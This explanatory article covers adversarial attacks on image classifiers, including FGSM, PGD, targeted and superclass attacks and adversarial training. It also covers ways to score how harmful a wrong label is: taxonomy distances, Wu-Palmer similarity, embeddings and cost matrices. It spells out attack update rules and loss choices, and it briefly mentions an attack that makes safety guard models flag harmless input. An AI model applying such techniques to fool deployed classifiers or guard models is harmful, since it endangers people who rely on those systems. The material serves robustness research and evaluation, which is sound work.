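# Which wrong label an adversarial attack produces, and how much it matters

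## How adversarial attacks change a classifier's label

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier give it the wrong label. The change can be too faint for a person to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect. Classifiers that work on other kinds of data have the same weakness. For example, an attacker can slightly alter a malicious program so that a malware classifier labels it harmless, even though it still does its damage.

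Most research on adversarial attacks counts how often the label changes. Some researchers think the new label also matters. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a car may do far more harm than one that mistakes a car for a bus. The mechanics are the same on either view, and they begin with how a classifier chooses a label.

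### From picture to label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Programs usually divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

The classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, has a fixed list of possible labels and computes one score for each. These raw scores are the logits, written *z*, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

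$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has only three labels, and a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, here "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the label depends only on which logit is largest.

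To change the label, an attacker has to raise another logit above the one for "cat". The logit for "dog" is 2 points below it and the logit for "truck" is 5 points below. "Truck" could still be easier to reach, because a given change to the pixels can move one logit much faster than another.

### Where the labels come from

The list of labels comes with the dataset. Much of the work on attacks uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Its companion CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures. CIFAR-100 also groups these "fine" classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as "trees", which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

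The sorting into superclasses is rough in places. Mushrooms are grouped with fruit and vegetables, though Krizhevsky admits in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that they are not really either. Vehicles are split between two superclasses, with buses, bicycles and pickup trucks in "vehicles 1" and streetcars, tractors and rockets in "vehicles 2". Under this grouping, mistaking a bus for a streetcar counts as an error between superclasses, but mistaking it for a bicycle does not.

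ImageNet is much larger, with 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words of the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges these from general to specific. For example, the synset for chair sits below the one for furniture (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021), and birds come under vertebrates, which come under organisms.

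When researchers report results "on ImageNet", they usually mean a 1,000-class subset that Russakovsky's team prepared for a yearly competition. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) lists 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in ImageNet's hierarchy. If a breed of dog is a class, for example, "dog" cannot be one. The hierarchy above these classes has many levels, whereas CIFAR-100 has only two levels of label. The classes are spread unevenly across the hierarchy, and only three fall under "person" (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), so ImageNet is poorly suited to studying mistakes about pedestrians.

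### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture could obviously get any label at all, so the definition of an attack needs a limit. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, state the usual one. Take a picture $x_0$ with true label $y_0$, and write $f(x)_j$ for the score that the classifier gives to label *j*. An adversarial example is any picture *x* with

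$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_j f(x)_j \neq y_0.$$

In the first condition, the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single number in the picture, and epsilon is the perturbation budget. The second condition means that the top-scoring label is wrong.

The most common limit on changes to CIFAR pictures is 8/255, which means each colour value may go up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a picture at once. Some papers instead limit the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. Both limits are meant to keep the picture looking the same to a person, but Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance tracks human perception perfectly.

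*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why a 3% change is enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with weights of average size 0.1, and every value is shifted by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score. Each shift adds very little, but together they add 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6 points, which is plenty to overturn a lead like the cat's. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work.

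### Projected gradient descent

The attacker still has to find out which direction to change each value, and uses a loss function to do so. A loss function measures how badly the classifier's output fits a given label. The standard choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to label *y*. For the cat photograph and the label "cat", the loss is about 0.13. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.01, the loss would be 4.6.

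Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's internal weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is a list of slopes, one per colour value, and the procedure that computes gradients in training computes this one too. Goodfellow and colleagues used only the sign of each slope and spent the whole budget in a single step:

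$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) made one network misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large limit.

One big step can overshoot because the slopes change as the picture changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the field's standard attack. It runs as follows for a budget of 8/255.

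1. Random start: add to every colour value a random amount within the budget. A value of 100 might begin at 105.
2. Gradient step: compute the gradient for the current picture and move every value by a small fixed amount, say 2/255, in the direction that its slope indicates. The 105 becomes 107.
3. Projection: bring back any value that has left the budget. A further step would take 107 to 109, and projection returns it to 108.

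The attacker then repeats the gradient step and the projection. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps while training their CIFAR-10 network and 20 for their hardest test. The testing framework presented in *Auto-ART* (2026) uses 100 steps by default, with the same step size and budget.

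Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at minor peaks of the loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns only the height of the loss, so it leaves open which wrong label the classifier gives at each peak.

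### Steering towards a chosen label

In the formula above, *y* is the true label and the plus sign moves the picture away from it. This is an untargeted attack: it succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. For a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the classifier gives one label *t* chosen in advance, the attacker puts *t* into the loss and reverses the sign:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, t))\big)$$

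Each step now makes the picture fit label *t* better. Both the minus sign and the new label are necessary, because a minus sign with the true label would only make the classifier more confident in the right answer. The rest of the attack, including the budget, stays the same. The superclass attack of Ma and colleagues uses this same update with targets from outside the true label's superclass.

The choice of loss matters too. Written in logits, cross-entropy is

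$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and its main rival, the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, is

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i.$$

The margin loss is the highest wrong-label logit minus the true label's logit. For the cat photograph it is 2 − 4 = −2, and it becomes positive exactly when another label has the highest logit. In the targeted version, the attacker minimises the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit. For "truck" this difference starts at 4 − (−1) = 5. A setting called kappa determines how far the target's logit should exceed the others before the attacker stops.

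Carlini and Wagner compared several losses on MNIST in searches for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen target label. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both always succeeded, but cross-entropy needed an average L2 change of 4.35 and the margin loss 3.47. Cross-entropy can also fail outright. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the slopes of the cross-entropy loss shrink towards zero, the computer rounds them to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this with a published defence for CIFAR-10 in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. PGD was ineffective against the defence until they divided all its logits by a constant, which changes none of its labels. The margin loss avoids this problem, though it can also have trouble when the scale of the logits is extreme.

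With either formula, an untargeted attack will probably move towards wrong labels to which the classifier already assigned a relatively high probability. The margin loss involves only the true label and the current runner-up, so an attacker who uses it pushes the input towards the runner-up. The gradient of cross-entropy includes every wrong label, weighted by its current probability.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

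The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked pictures paired with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part of adversarial training is the attack, a search for the change δ that most increases the classifier's loss. The outer part, ordinary training, adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss on average over the dataset. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images.

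Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network against FGSM, which takes less computation than stronger attacks, and cut its error on FGSM-attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network trained to resist one attack may still fail against a stronger one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 correctly labelled 84.89% of unaltered pictures and 0.00% of pictures under a strong attack.

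Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that still get the right label when someone attacks each of them within the budget. It depends on the attack, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. An attack's strength depends partly on what the attacker knows. PGD needs the network's gradients, and so its weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker without this access can build a substitute network, attack that, and hope that the altered pictures also fool the original, which is called transfer. Mądry and colleagues tested both approaches on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which labeled 87.3% of untouched pictures correctly. Seven steps of white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Pictures made on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and pictures made on a copy without adversarial training reduced it only to 86.0%.

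Attacks also differ in how thoroughly they search. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning variants of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In nearly every case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%.

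*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The most robust model for each dataset scored as follows.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

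The newest of these models date from 2024. The ImageNet figure is not directly comparable with the others because it is for half the budget. On CIFAR-100, attacks still make the best-defended model mislabel about 30 pictures in every 100 that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Robust accuracy counts each of these as one error, whether a willow is labelled an oak or a tank.

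## The argument that harm depends on the wrong label

Several groups of researchers think that counting every wrong label equally is the wrong way to score attacks. Their argument has three premises:

1. A system that uses a classifier acts on the label, and different labels trigger different actions.
2. An attacker wants a particular outcome, and a wrong label is only a means to it.
3. Two attacks that change the label equally often can produce different labels.

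If harm depends on which wrong label an attack produces, the attack's success rate (the share of inputs whose label it changes) does not show how much damage it does. Suppose one attack changes the label on 90 of 100 pictures of pedestrians, always to "cyclist", and another changes it on only 60, always to "open road". A car that brakes for cyclists would still brake in all 90 cases but would drive on in the 60, so the attack with the lower success rate would do more harm.

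The reasoning is hard to fault, so the dispute is about the three premises, which are all empirical. Whether different labels trigger different actions depends on the system. A car, for example, may brake for any obstacle, whatever its label. Attackers also have different goals. Someone spreading a malicious program needs it to be labeled "benign", but someone who only wants to embarrass a company may be happy with any error.

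The easiest claim to check is that equally successful attacks can produce different labels. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, ran seven attacks on a picture of a mixing bowl. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between two labels, changed the label to "eggnog", a drink that usually appears in a bowl. Other attacks produced "wool" and "viaduct". All of these count equally towards the success rate. One picture is not enough to tell how often the labels differ.

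### Who made the argument

The idea is older than attacks on neural networks. As Zhang and Evans note, Dalvi and colleagues modeled an adversary who weighs costs in their 2004 study of spam filters. An early version for images appears in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which describes how attacks on ImageNet classifiers can produce "uninteresting" mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. To avoid these, it aimed for the label that the classifier ranks least likely, so that a dog might be labeled an airplane. The paper did not yet connect the mistakes with harm.

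Zhang and Evans argued in 2018 that only some mistakes help an attacker. Labelling a malicious program benign does more damage than labelling a benign one malicious, and a cheque forger profits if a machine misreads the digits in the forger's favour. They concluded that training a network to resist every mistake uses much of its capacity on mistakes that do not matter.

Later papers, mostly from computer vision, tended to judge a mistake by how far the wrong label was in meaning from the right one, rather than by its cost. Mopuri and colleagues contrasted a mix-up between dog breeds with a misread stop sign. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs, so an attack can score well there just by swapping one breed for another. Ma and colleagues, who supplied the example of the pedestrian mistaken for a car, called treating all mistakes equally a "fundamental flaw" in how researchers assess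 attacks and defences. They also raised an ethical concern about datasets that include sensitive features such as ethnicity, gender, disability or age, where a mistake between groups could be worse than one within a group.

The term "adversarial severity" comes from *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021), which gives the example of video surveillance. An attack that changes "playing" to "running" matters little, but one that changes "robbing" to "running" could hide a crime. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees a Persian cat. Mistaking it for a Siamese cat is trivial, but mistaking it for a sign that sets a minimum speed of 120 km/h could cause a serious accident.

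Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, asked whether an attack is successful if it causes only a mild mistake, such as confusing two brown dog breeds, which may just be a plausible error. They thought the answer depends on the context. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) continues this line of work by using language models to choose target labels that are close to the true label in meaning or far from it.

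Some of these researchers seem not to have known about the others' work. Ma and colleagues wrote that all earlier work on neural networks treated mistakes equally, although Zhang and Evans had already published a method for weighting them. Ozbulak and colleagues described the wrong labels that untargeted attacks produce as an unexplored topic, a year after Mopuri's team compared them.

The examples are also more dramatic than the experiments. Jeanneret's team tested its attacks on photographs of 1,010 kinds of living things, arranged in an evolutionary tree, not on surveillance video. Kumano's team used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and grouped the labels by visual similarity. The experiments mostly measure how far apart two labels are, which may be a poor guide to harm, because the harm in the examples comes from what a system does with the wrong label. Kumano's team points out that labels could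 be grouped by danger instead, and Ma's team lets users define their own groups.

### Why not resist every error?

A classifier that resisted every error would also resist the harmful ones, and nobody would have to decide which errors are harmful. But it may not be possible to build such a classifier.

Zhang and Evans appeal here to a theorem from *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). It applies when the inputs are "concentrated", which means that any set containing at least half of the probability lies close to almost everything else. Tosses of 10,000 fair coins are an example. About half of all outcomes have 5,000 heads or fewer, and 99.9% have 5,155 or fewer, so turning over at most 155 coins is enough to get from almost any outcome into the lower half.

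Now suppose that a classifier takes such a row of coins as its input and is wrong on about 1% of rows, namely those with 4,883 heads or fewer. These rows are its error region, written $\mathcal{E}$. An attacker who may turn over *b* coins can cause an error from any row in the enlarged region

$$\mathcal{E}_b = \{x : d(x, \mathcal{E}) \le b\},$$

where *d* is the number of coins that differ. With *b* = 117, the enlarged region contains about half of all rows. With *b* = 272, less than 3% of the coins, it contains 99.9% of them. A classifier that was right 99% of the time is now almost always wrong. Choosing a different 1% of rows for the errors would not help, because on coin tosses every other error region grows at least as fast.

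The general proof follows the same two steps. First, half of the space lies close to an error region of fixed size. Second, nearly all the rest lies close to that half. For many natural families of inputs with *n* dimensions, the change needed to reach an error grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the input as *n* increases.

This supports counting harmful errors separately, but less than it first appears to. In the theorem, an "error" can be any undesired event, so the same reasoning covers harmful errors unless they are extremely rare to begin with. Even rarity adds little protection. Errors that made up one row in a million would be 10,000 times rarer than errors that made up one row in a hundred, but the attacker would only have to turn over about twice as many coins from a typical row (238 instead of 117).

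It is also unclear whether pictures behave like coin tosses. To test this, Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans searched CIFAR-10 for an error region that grows as little as possible under attack (*Empirically Measuring Concentration*, 2019). They found one that covers about 14% of the test pictures, and about 29% once an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry's team was wrong on 13% of untouched pictures and 53% of attacked ones, so concentration alone cannot explain why that network does so badly under attack. However, the search found only a region, and no one knows whether a network could learn to confine its errors to it.

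Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give another reason not to treat the theorem as final. They prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the pictures of each class occupy small regions that are far enough apart. Real photographs may be like this, since people are barely affected by the changes that fool networks. But the proof does not give a general way to find the classifier.

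The better reply is that trained models are still far from resisting every error, as the earlier robust accuracies show. Robustness also lowers accuracy on untouched pictures. The ten most robust CIFAR-100 models in Bunzel's survey label 74.87% of untouched pictures correctly on average, about 21 percentage points below the best ordinary model. The gap on ImageNet is 13 points.

More data and larger networks improve robustness, but perhaps not enough. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people.

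In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They sampled the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently labels "cat", most of which look nothing like cats. These images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. The network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that any picture of a dog or a plane lies close to it. The most robust networks they tested have the same problem to a lesser degree. As long as it persists, defenders have to choose which errors to prevent first, and they can't use robust accuracy to choose because it counts all errors equally.

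### Targeted attacks already aim at a chosen label

Researchers have run targeted attacks for years, and these can measure how often an attack produces one chosen harmful label. That test is incomplete because an attacker may be equally happy with several labels.

Suppose a car would drive on if a pedestrian were labelled "open road", "shadow" or "lane marking", and an attacker can produce each label on a different 20 of 100 pedestrian pictures. A test that targets only "open road" gives a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who accepts any of the three labels succeeds on 60 pictures. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that targeted attacks also usually need larger changes than untargeted ones, so a test with one target can make a model look safer than it is.

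Zhang and Evans therefore give each true class *j* a set of harmful labels, written $\Omega_j$. A picture counts as safe only if no allowed change can produce any label in the set. For a single harmful target *t*,

$$\{t\} \subseteq \Omega_j \subseteq \{\text{every label except } j\}.$$

The best possible attack aimed at any label in the set of harmful labels succeeds at least as often as the best attack aimed only at *t*, one label in that set, and at most as often as the best untargeted attack, so a targeted test can understate the danger and an untargeted test can overstate it. In a superclass attack, the set contains every label outside the true label's superclass.

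The objection is right about the tools, since an evaluator can test a whole set of labels by running one targeted attack after another. The attack by Ma's team works this way. But the older tests lacked a score that counts success on any label in the set.

### The evaluator may not know what the attacker wants

An evaluator has to know what counts as harm to list the harmful labels, and the standard datasets give little basis for deciding. Zhang and Evans admit that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy datasets in which no mistake is obviously harmful, so they had to make up how harmful each mistake would be.

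Guesses about an attacker's aims can also be backwards. Someone who wants to block legitimate users would want false alarms, even though these seem like the safe kind of error. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) presents an attack that makes guard models, which screen inputs for unsafe content, label harmless inputs as unsafe. Even the cheque forger could want the number misread in either direction, since the person receiving the money gains from a larger number and the person paying it gains from a smaller one. Zhang and Evans ran separate experiments for the two directions.

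An evaluator can often judge harm without knowing the attacker's motives. Zhang and Evans use a cost matrix, a table of how much each mistake harms whoever deploys the model, and a carmaker knows that missing a pedestrian is a disaster whatever the attacker intended. Ordinary success rate also relies on a guess about harm, and probably a bad one for most systems, because it amounts to a cost matrix in which every mistake is equally harmful.

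The objection is stronger for a general-purpose classifier, because its developer cannot foresee every use. In that case, the evaluator can publish the results for every pair of true and wrong labels, as Zhang and Evans did for the ten digits of MNIST, and let users weight each error by the harm it would cause in their own application.

### Ignoring mild errors could hide weaknesses

If an invisible change makes a classifier label a Persian cat as a Siamese, something is wrong with the classifier, even if nobody is hurt. Mopuri and colleagues grant that all label changes should count equally when measuring robustness. A mild error may also reflect the attack more than the model. An untargeted attack isn't designed to favor labels far from the correct one, so the same picture might have been labeled a speed sign if the attacker had tried for that.

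An error that is mild for one user can be serious for another. CIFAR-10's ten classes fall into animals and vehicles, and under that grouping a ship labelled "airplane" is still in the right category, but a coastguard might consider the error serious.

In testing, the problem is simple to fix by reporting both how many errors there are and how severe they are. Jeanneret and colleagues give robust accuracy alongside a measure of how far the wrong labels are from the correct ones, so a large number of errors stays visible even when the errors are mild. Training is harder because a defender who concentrates on some mistakes has to neglect others. In the method of Zhang and Evans, a mistake that the defender has rated as harmless adds nothing to the part of the loss that rewards robustness. If that rating is wrong and the mistake is dangerous, training does not reward the network for resisting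 it.

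## Scoring a wrong label by distance in meaning or by cost

An evaluator who scores wrong labels by severity needs a number for every pair of true and predicted labels. Most researchers use distance in meaning, because taxonomies and language models already supply it. Estimating the harm of each mistake directly takes more work, but harm is what the score is meant to measure.

### Superclasses and taxonomies

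The simplest measure is whether the new label has left the superclass. Kumano and colleagues write $S(y)$ for the set of fine classes in the superclass of *y*, including *y* itself. An altered picture $x^*$ counts as a success for the attacker only if

$$f(x^*) \notin S(y),$$

where $f(x^*)$ is the label that the classifier gives it. Superclass accuracy is the share of pictures for which the label stays inside the set.

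The strictness of this test depends on the size of the groups. In CIFAR-100, every superclass has five fine classes, so 4 of the 99 possible wrong labels count as mild. For ImageNet, Kumano's team used 558 superclasses with an average of 1.79 classes each. At least 116 of these must contain a single class. For those classes every error counts as severe, so the test gives the same result as the ordinary success rate.

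A yes-or-no measure also gives the same score to a cat labelled "dog" and a cat labelled "truck" if both labels lie outside "cats". A taxonomy with several levels allows for degrees. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, measure severity by the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of the two labels, which is the most specific category that contains both:

$$d(y, \hat{y}) = \text{height of } \mathrm{LCA}(y, \hat{y})$$

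The height of a category is the number of steps from it down to the furthest fine class below it. Suppose a small taxonomy has "cats" and "dogs" at height 1, "animals" at height 2 and "things" at height 3. For a picture of a Persian cat, the correct label is at distance 0, "Siamese cat" at 1, "beagle" at 2 and "minivan" at 3. The average mistake, which Jeanneret and colleagues report for models under attack, is the mean of these distances over the misclassified pictures.

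Average distances from different taxonomies are not comparable. Bertinetto's team trained the same kind of network on two datasets, one with a 13-level hierarchy taken from WordNet and one with an 8-level biological taxonomy. The average distance of a mistake was 6.97 on the first and 2.43 on the second, mainly because the first tree is taller.

Steps within one tree also differ in importance. The number of classes under a category grows roughly exponentially with its height. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that in a tree where every category splits in two, each extra level doubles the number of classes the model might have confused. They add that earlier work assumed every link in the tree matters equally. So a mistake at distance 4 is worse than one at distance 2, but there is no good reason to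 call it twice as bad.

### Similarity between words

Wu-Palmer similarity also uses a taxonomy, usually WordNet, but takes account of how specific the shared category is. Wu and Palmer devised it in 1994 to help choose verbs in translation, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*. In the notation of *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011), with $c_3$ for the most specific category above both $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is

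$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,d(c_3)}{d(c_1) + d(c_2)}.$$

Here *d* is depth, the number of steps down from the top of the taxonomy. The score is 1 for identical labels and falls towards 0 as they diverge. *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013) gives the example of fever and diarrhoea, which both lie two steps below "signs and symptoms", a category at depth 3. Their similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. If the shared category were at depth 10, the same two-step gap would give 20/24, or 0.83.

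The scores tend to be high. Mopuri and colleagues found that half of all pairs of ImageNet labels score above 0.4, and that "brain coral" and "jackfruit" score 0.46. They therefore set a threshold and counted a label change as severe only if the similarity between the old and new labels fell below it. Their measure, QI-Wup ("quantized inverse Wu-Palmer"), is the share of pictures with such a change. They think the threshold should depend on where the model will be used, for example in a home or in the military, but they chose 0.7 based on the distribution of the scores. About 95% of pairs score below 0.7, so nearly any label picked at random would count as severe.

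WordNet is also awkward to use. Someone has to match each label to the right entry by hand, and many distant pairs have exactly the same score, as *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* points out. That paper replaces WordNet with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text, here the name of the label. The similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

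$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{e(a)\cdot e(b)}{\|e(a)\|\,\|e(b)\|}$$

Labels whose embeddings point in the same direction score 1. The score needs no taxonomy and produces few ties, but it depends on the language model and the exact wording of the labels. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, which would have identical embeddings if only the name were used.

The finer measures may not add much to a simple grouping. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) scored the mistakes of several CIFAR-100 networks both by the length of the shortest path between the labels in WordNet and by the share of mistakes that stayed in the right superclass. The two measures showed almost identical trends.

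### Similarity inside the model

A classifier also contains a measure of similarity between its labels. Its last layer has a list of weights for each class, $W_i$, and the logit for a class is high when the signal from the previous layer lines up with that list. Mopuri's team treats the list as the network's template for the class and defines visual similarity as the cosine between two templates:

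$$\mathrm{Vis}(i, j) = \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

QI-Vis is the share of pictures whose labels before and after the attack have a visual similarity below 0.1. It can disagree with QI-Wup, which is based on Wu-Palmer similarity in meaning. In two examples, the labels had Wu-Palmer similarities of only 0.35 and 0.46, so both mistakes were severe in meaning, but they were visually mild because their visual similarities of 0.17 and 0.23 were above the 0.1 cutoff.

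*NetSat* (Filus and Domańska, 2023) introduced the Dissimilarity Metric, which uses the same templates but replaces the raw cosine with a rank. For each picture, the evaluator ranks all the other classes by how similar their templates are to the true class's template. The picture's score is the predicted label's rank divided by the highest rank, and the metric is the average score over all pictures. With 1,000 classes, a correct label scores 0, the most similar wrong label scores about 0.001, and the least similar scores 1.

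Both measures use a network's own weights to judge how bad its errors are, so if a poorly trained network has similar templates for "pedestrian" and "lamppost", confusing the two will look mild. The templates also differ between networks, so *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing* warns against using them to compare architectures. Mopuri's team was less worried, because the similarities varied little across the four networks they tested. However, the average variance was 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.025 and is not negligible next to a threshold of 0.1.

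Mopuri's team also proposed a measure that ignores what the new label is. The "fooling rate at rank K", or FR@K, is the share of pictures whose original label is no longer among the classifier's top K labels after the attack. With K = 1 it is the ordinary success rate, which would suit a car that acts only on the top label. K = 5 would suit a photo search tool that stores five labels per picture, because an attack achieves little there if the right label only drops to second place.

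### Asking a person

Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, would change the definition of a successful attack instead of adding a score to it. They argue that an attack that gets a picture of a mug labeled "turnip" would succeed, but one that gets it labeled "cup" would fail, because "cup" still describes what is in the picture.

They also had a practical reason. They were attacking Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, and did not have its list of possible labels. The service might return "dog" for a picture of a basenji because it has no label for the breed. So one person spent about 27 hours comparing the service's labels with the true label for 400 pictures, each in its original form and in three attacked versions. An untargeted attack counted as successful only if none of the service's top ten labels was related to the true label.

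By that standard, the service's object detector already failed on 31.5% of the unaltered pictures. The strongest attack raised the figure to 62.5%, so about half of its apparent success was there before the attack. Any severity score needs such a baseline, since models also make severe mistakes without an attacker.

A single judge is a weak basis for a measure, and Zhao's team says that future work should use several and check whether they agree. They might well disagree, because whether two labels are related depends on what matters in the picture. In one case the true label was "espresso" and the answers included "tableware" and "dishware". Those answers describe the cup but not the coffee, so the attack succeeded only if the coffee is what matters. The attacker's purpose matters too. Someone who alters a photograph of their bedroom to hide that it shows the inside of their home gains nothing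 if the classifier answers "living room".

### The cost matrix

A cost matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm done when the model labels something of class *j* as class *k*, and correct labels cost 0. For *N* attacked pictures with true labels $y_i$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$, the average harm is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{y_i \hat{y}_i}.$$

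Zhang and Evans allow either a binary matrix, in which each mistake matters (1) or does not (0), or a real-valued matrix, whose entries can be any non-negative number. They also define a certified version of the average, which counts every costly label that they cannot rule out by proof.

Each distance measure is a way to fill in this table. For the superclass test, an evaluator enters 0 for labels inside the superclass and 1 for labels outside it. Karthik's team enters LCA heights. A table of distances is always symmetric, since the distance from "pedestrian" to "road" is the same as from "road" to "pedestrian". But a car that mistakes an empty road for a pedestrian brakes for no reason, while the opposite mistake may kill someone. A cost matrix can give these two mistakes different entries.

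### Two attacks on 100 pedestrians

Suppose two attacks each alter the same 100 pictures of pedestrians. The costs below are invented and assume that a car is most careful around cyclists and less careful around other cars, and does not slow down for open road. The distances are LCA heights in a taxonomy that is also invented.

| | Cost | Distance | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cyclist" | 1 | 1 | 80 | 10 |
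| Labelled "car" | 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Labelled "road" | 20 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Still labelled "pedestrian" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| **Success rate** | | | 90% | 50% |
| **Average cost, all pictures** | | | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| **Average distance, successes only** | | | 1.13 | 2.4 |
| **Average distance, all pictures** | | | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Attack A has a much higher success rate than attack B, but B does about four times as much harm. A's total cost is 80 × 1 + 8 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 160, or 1.6 per picture, and B's is 10 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 30 × 20 = 660, or 6.6 per picture.

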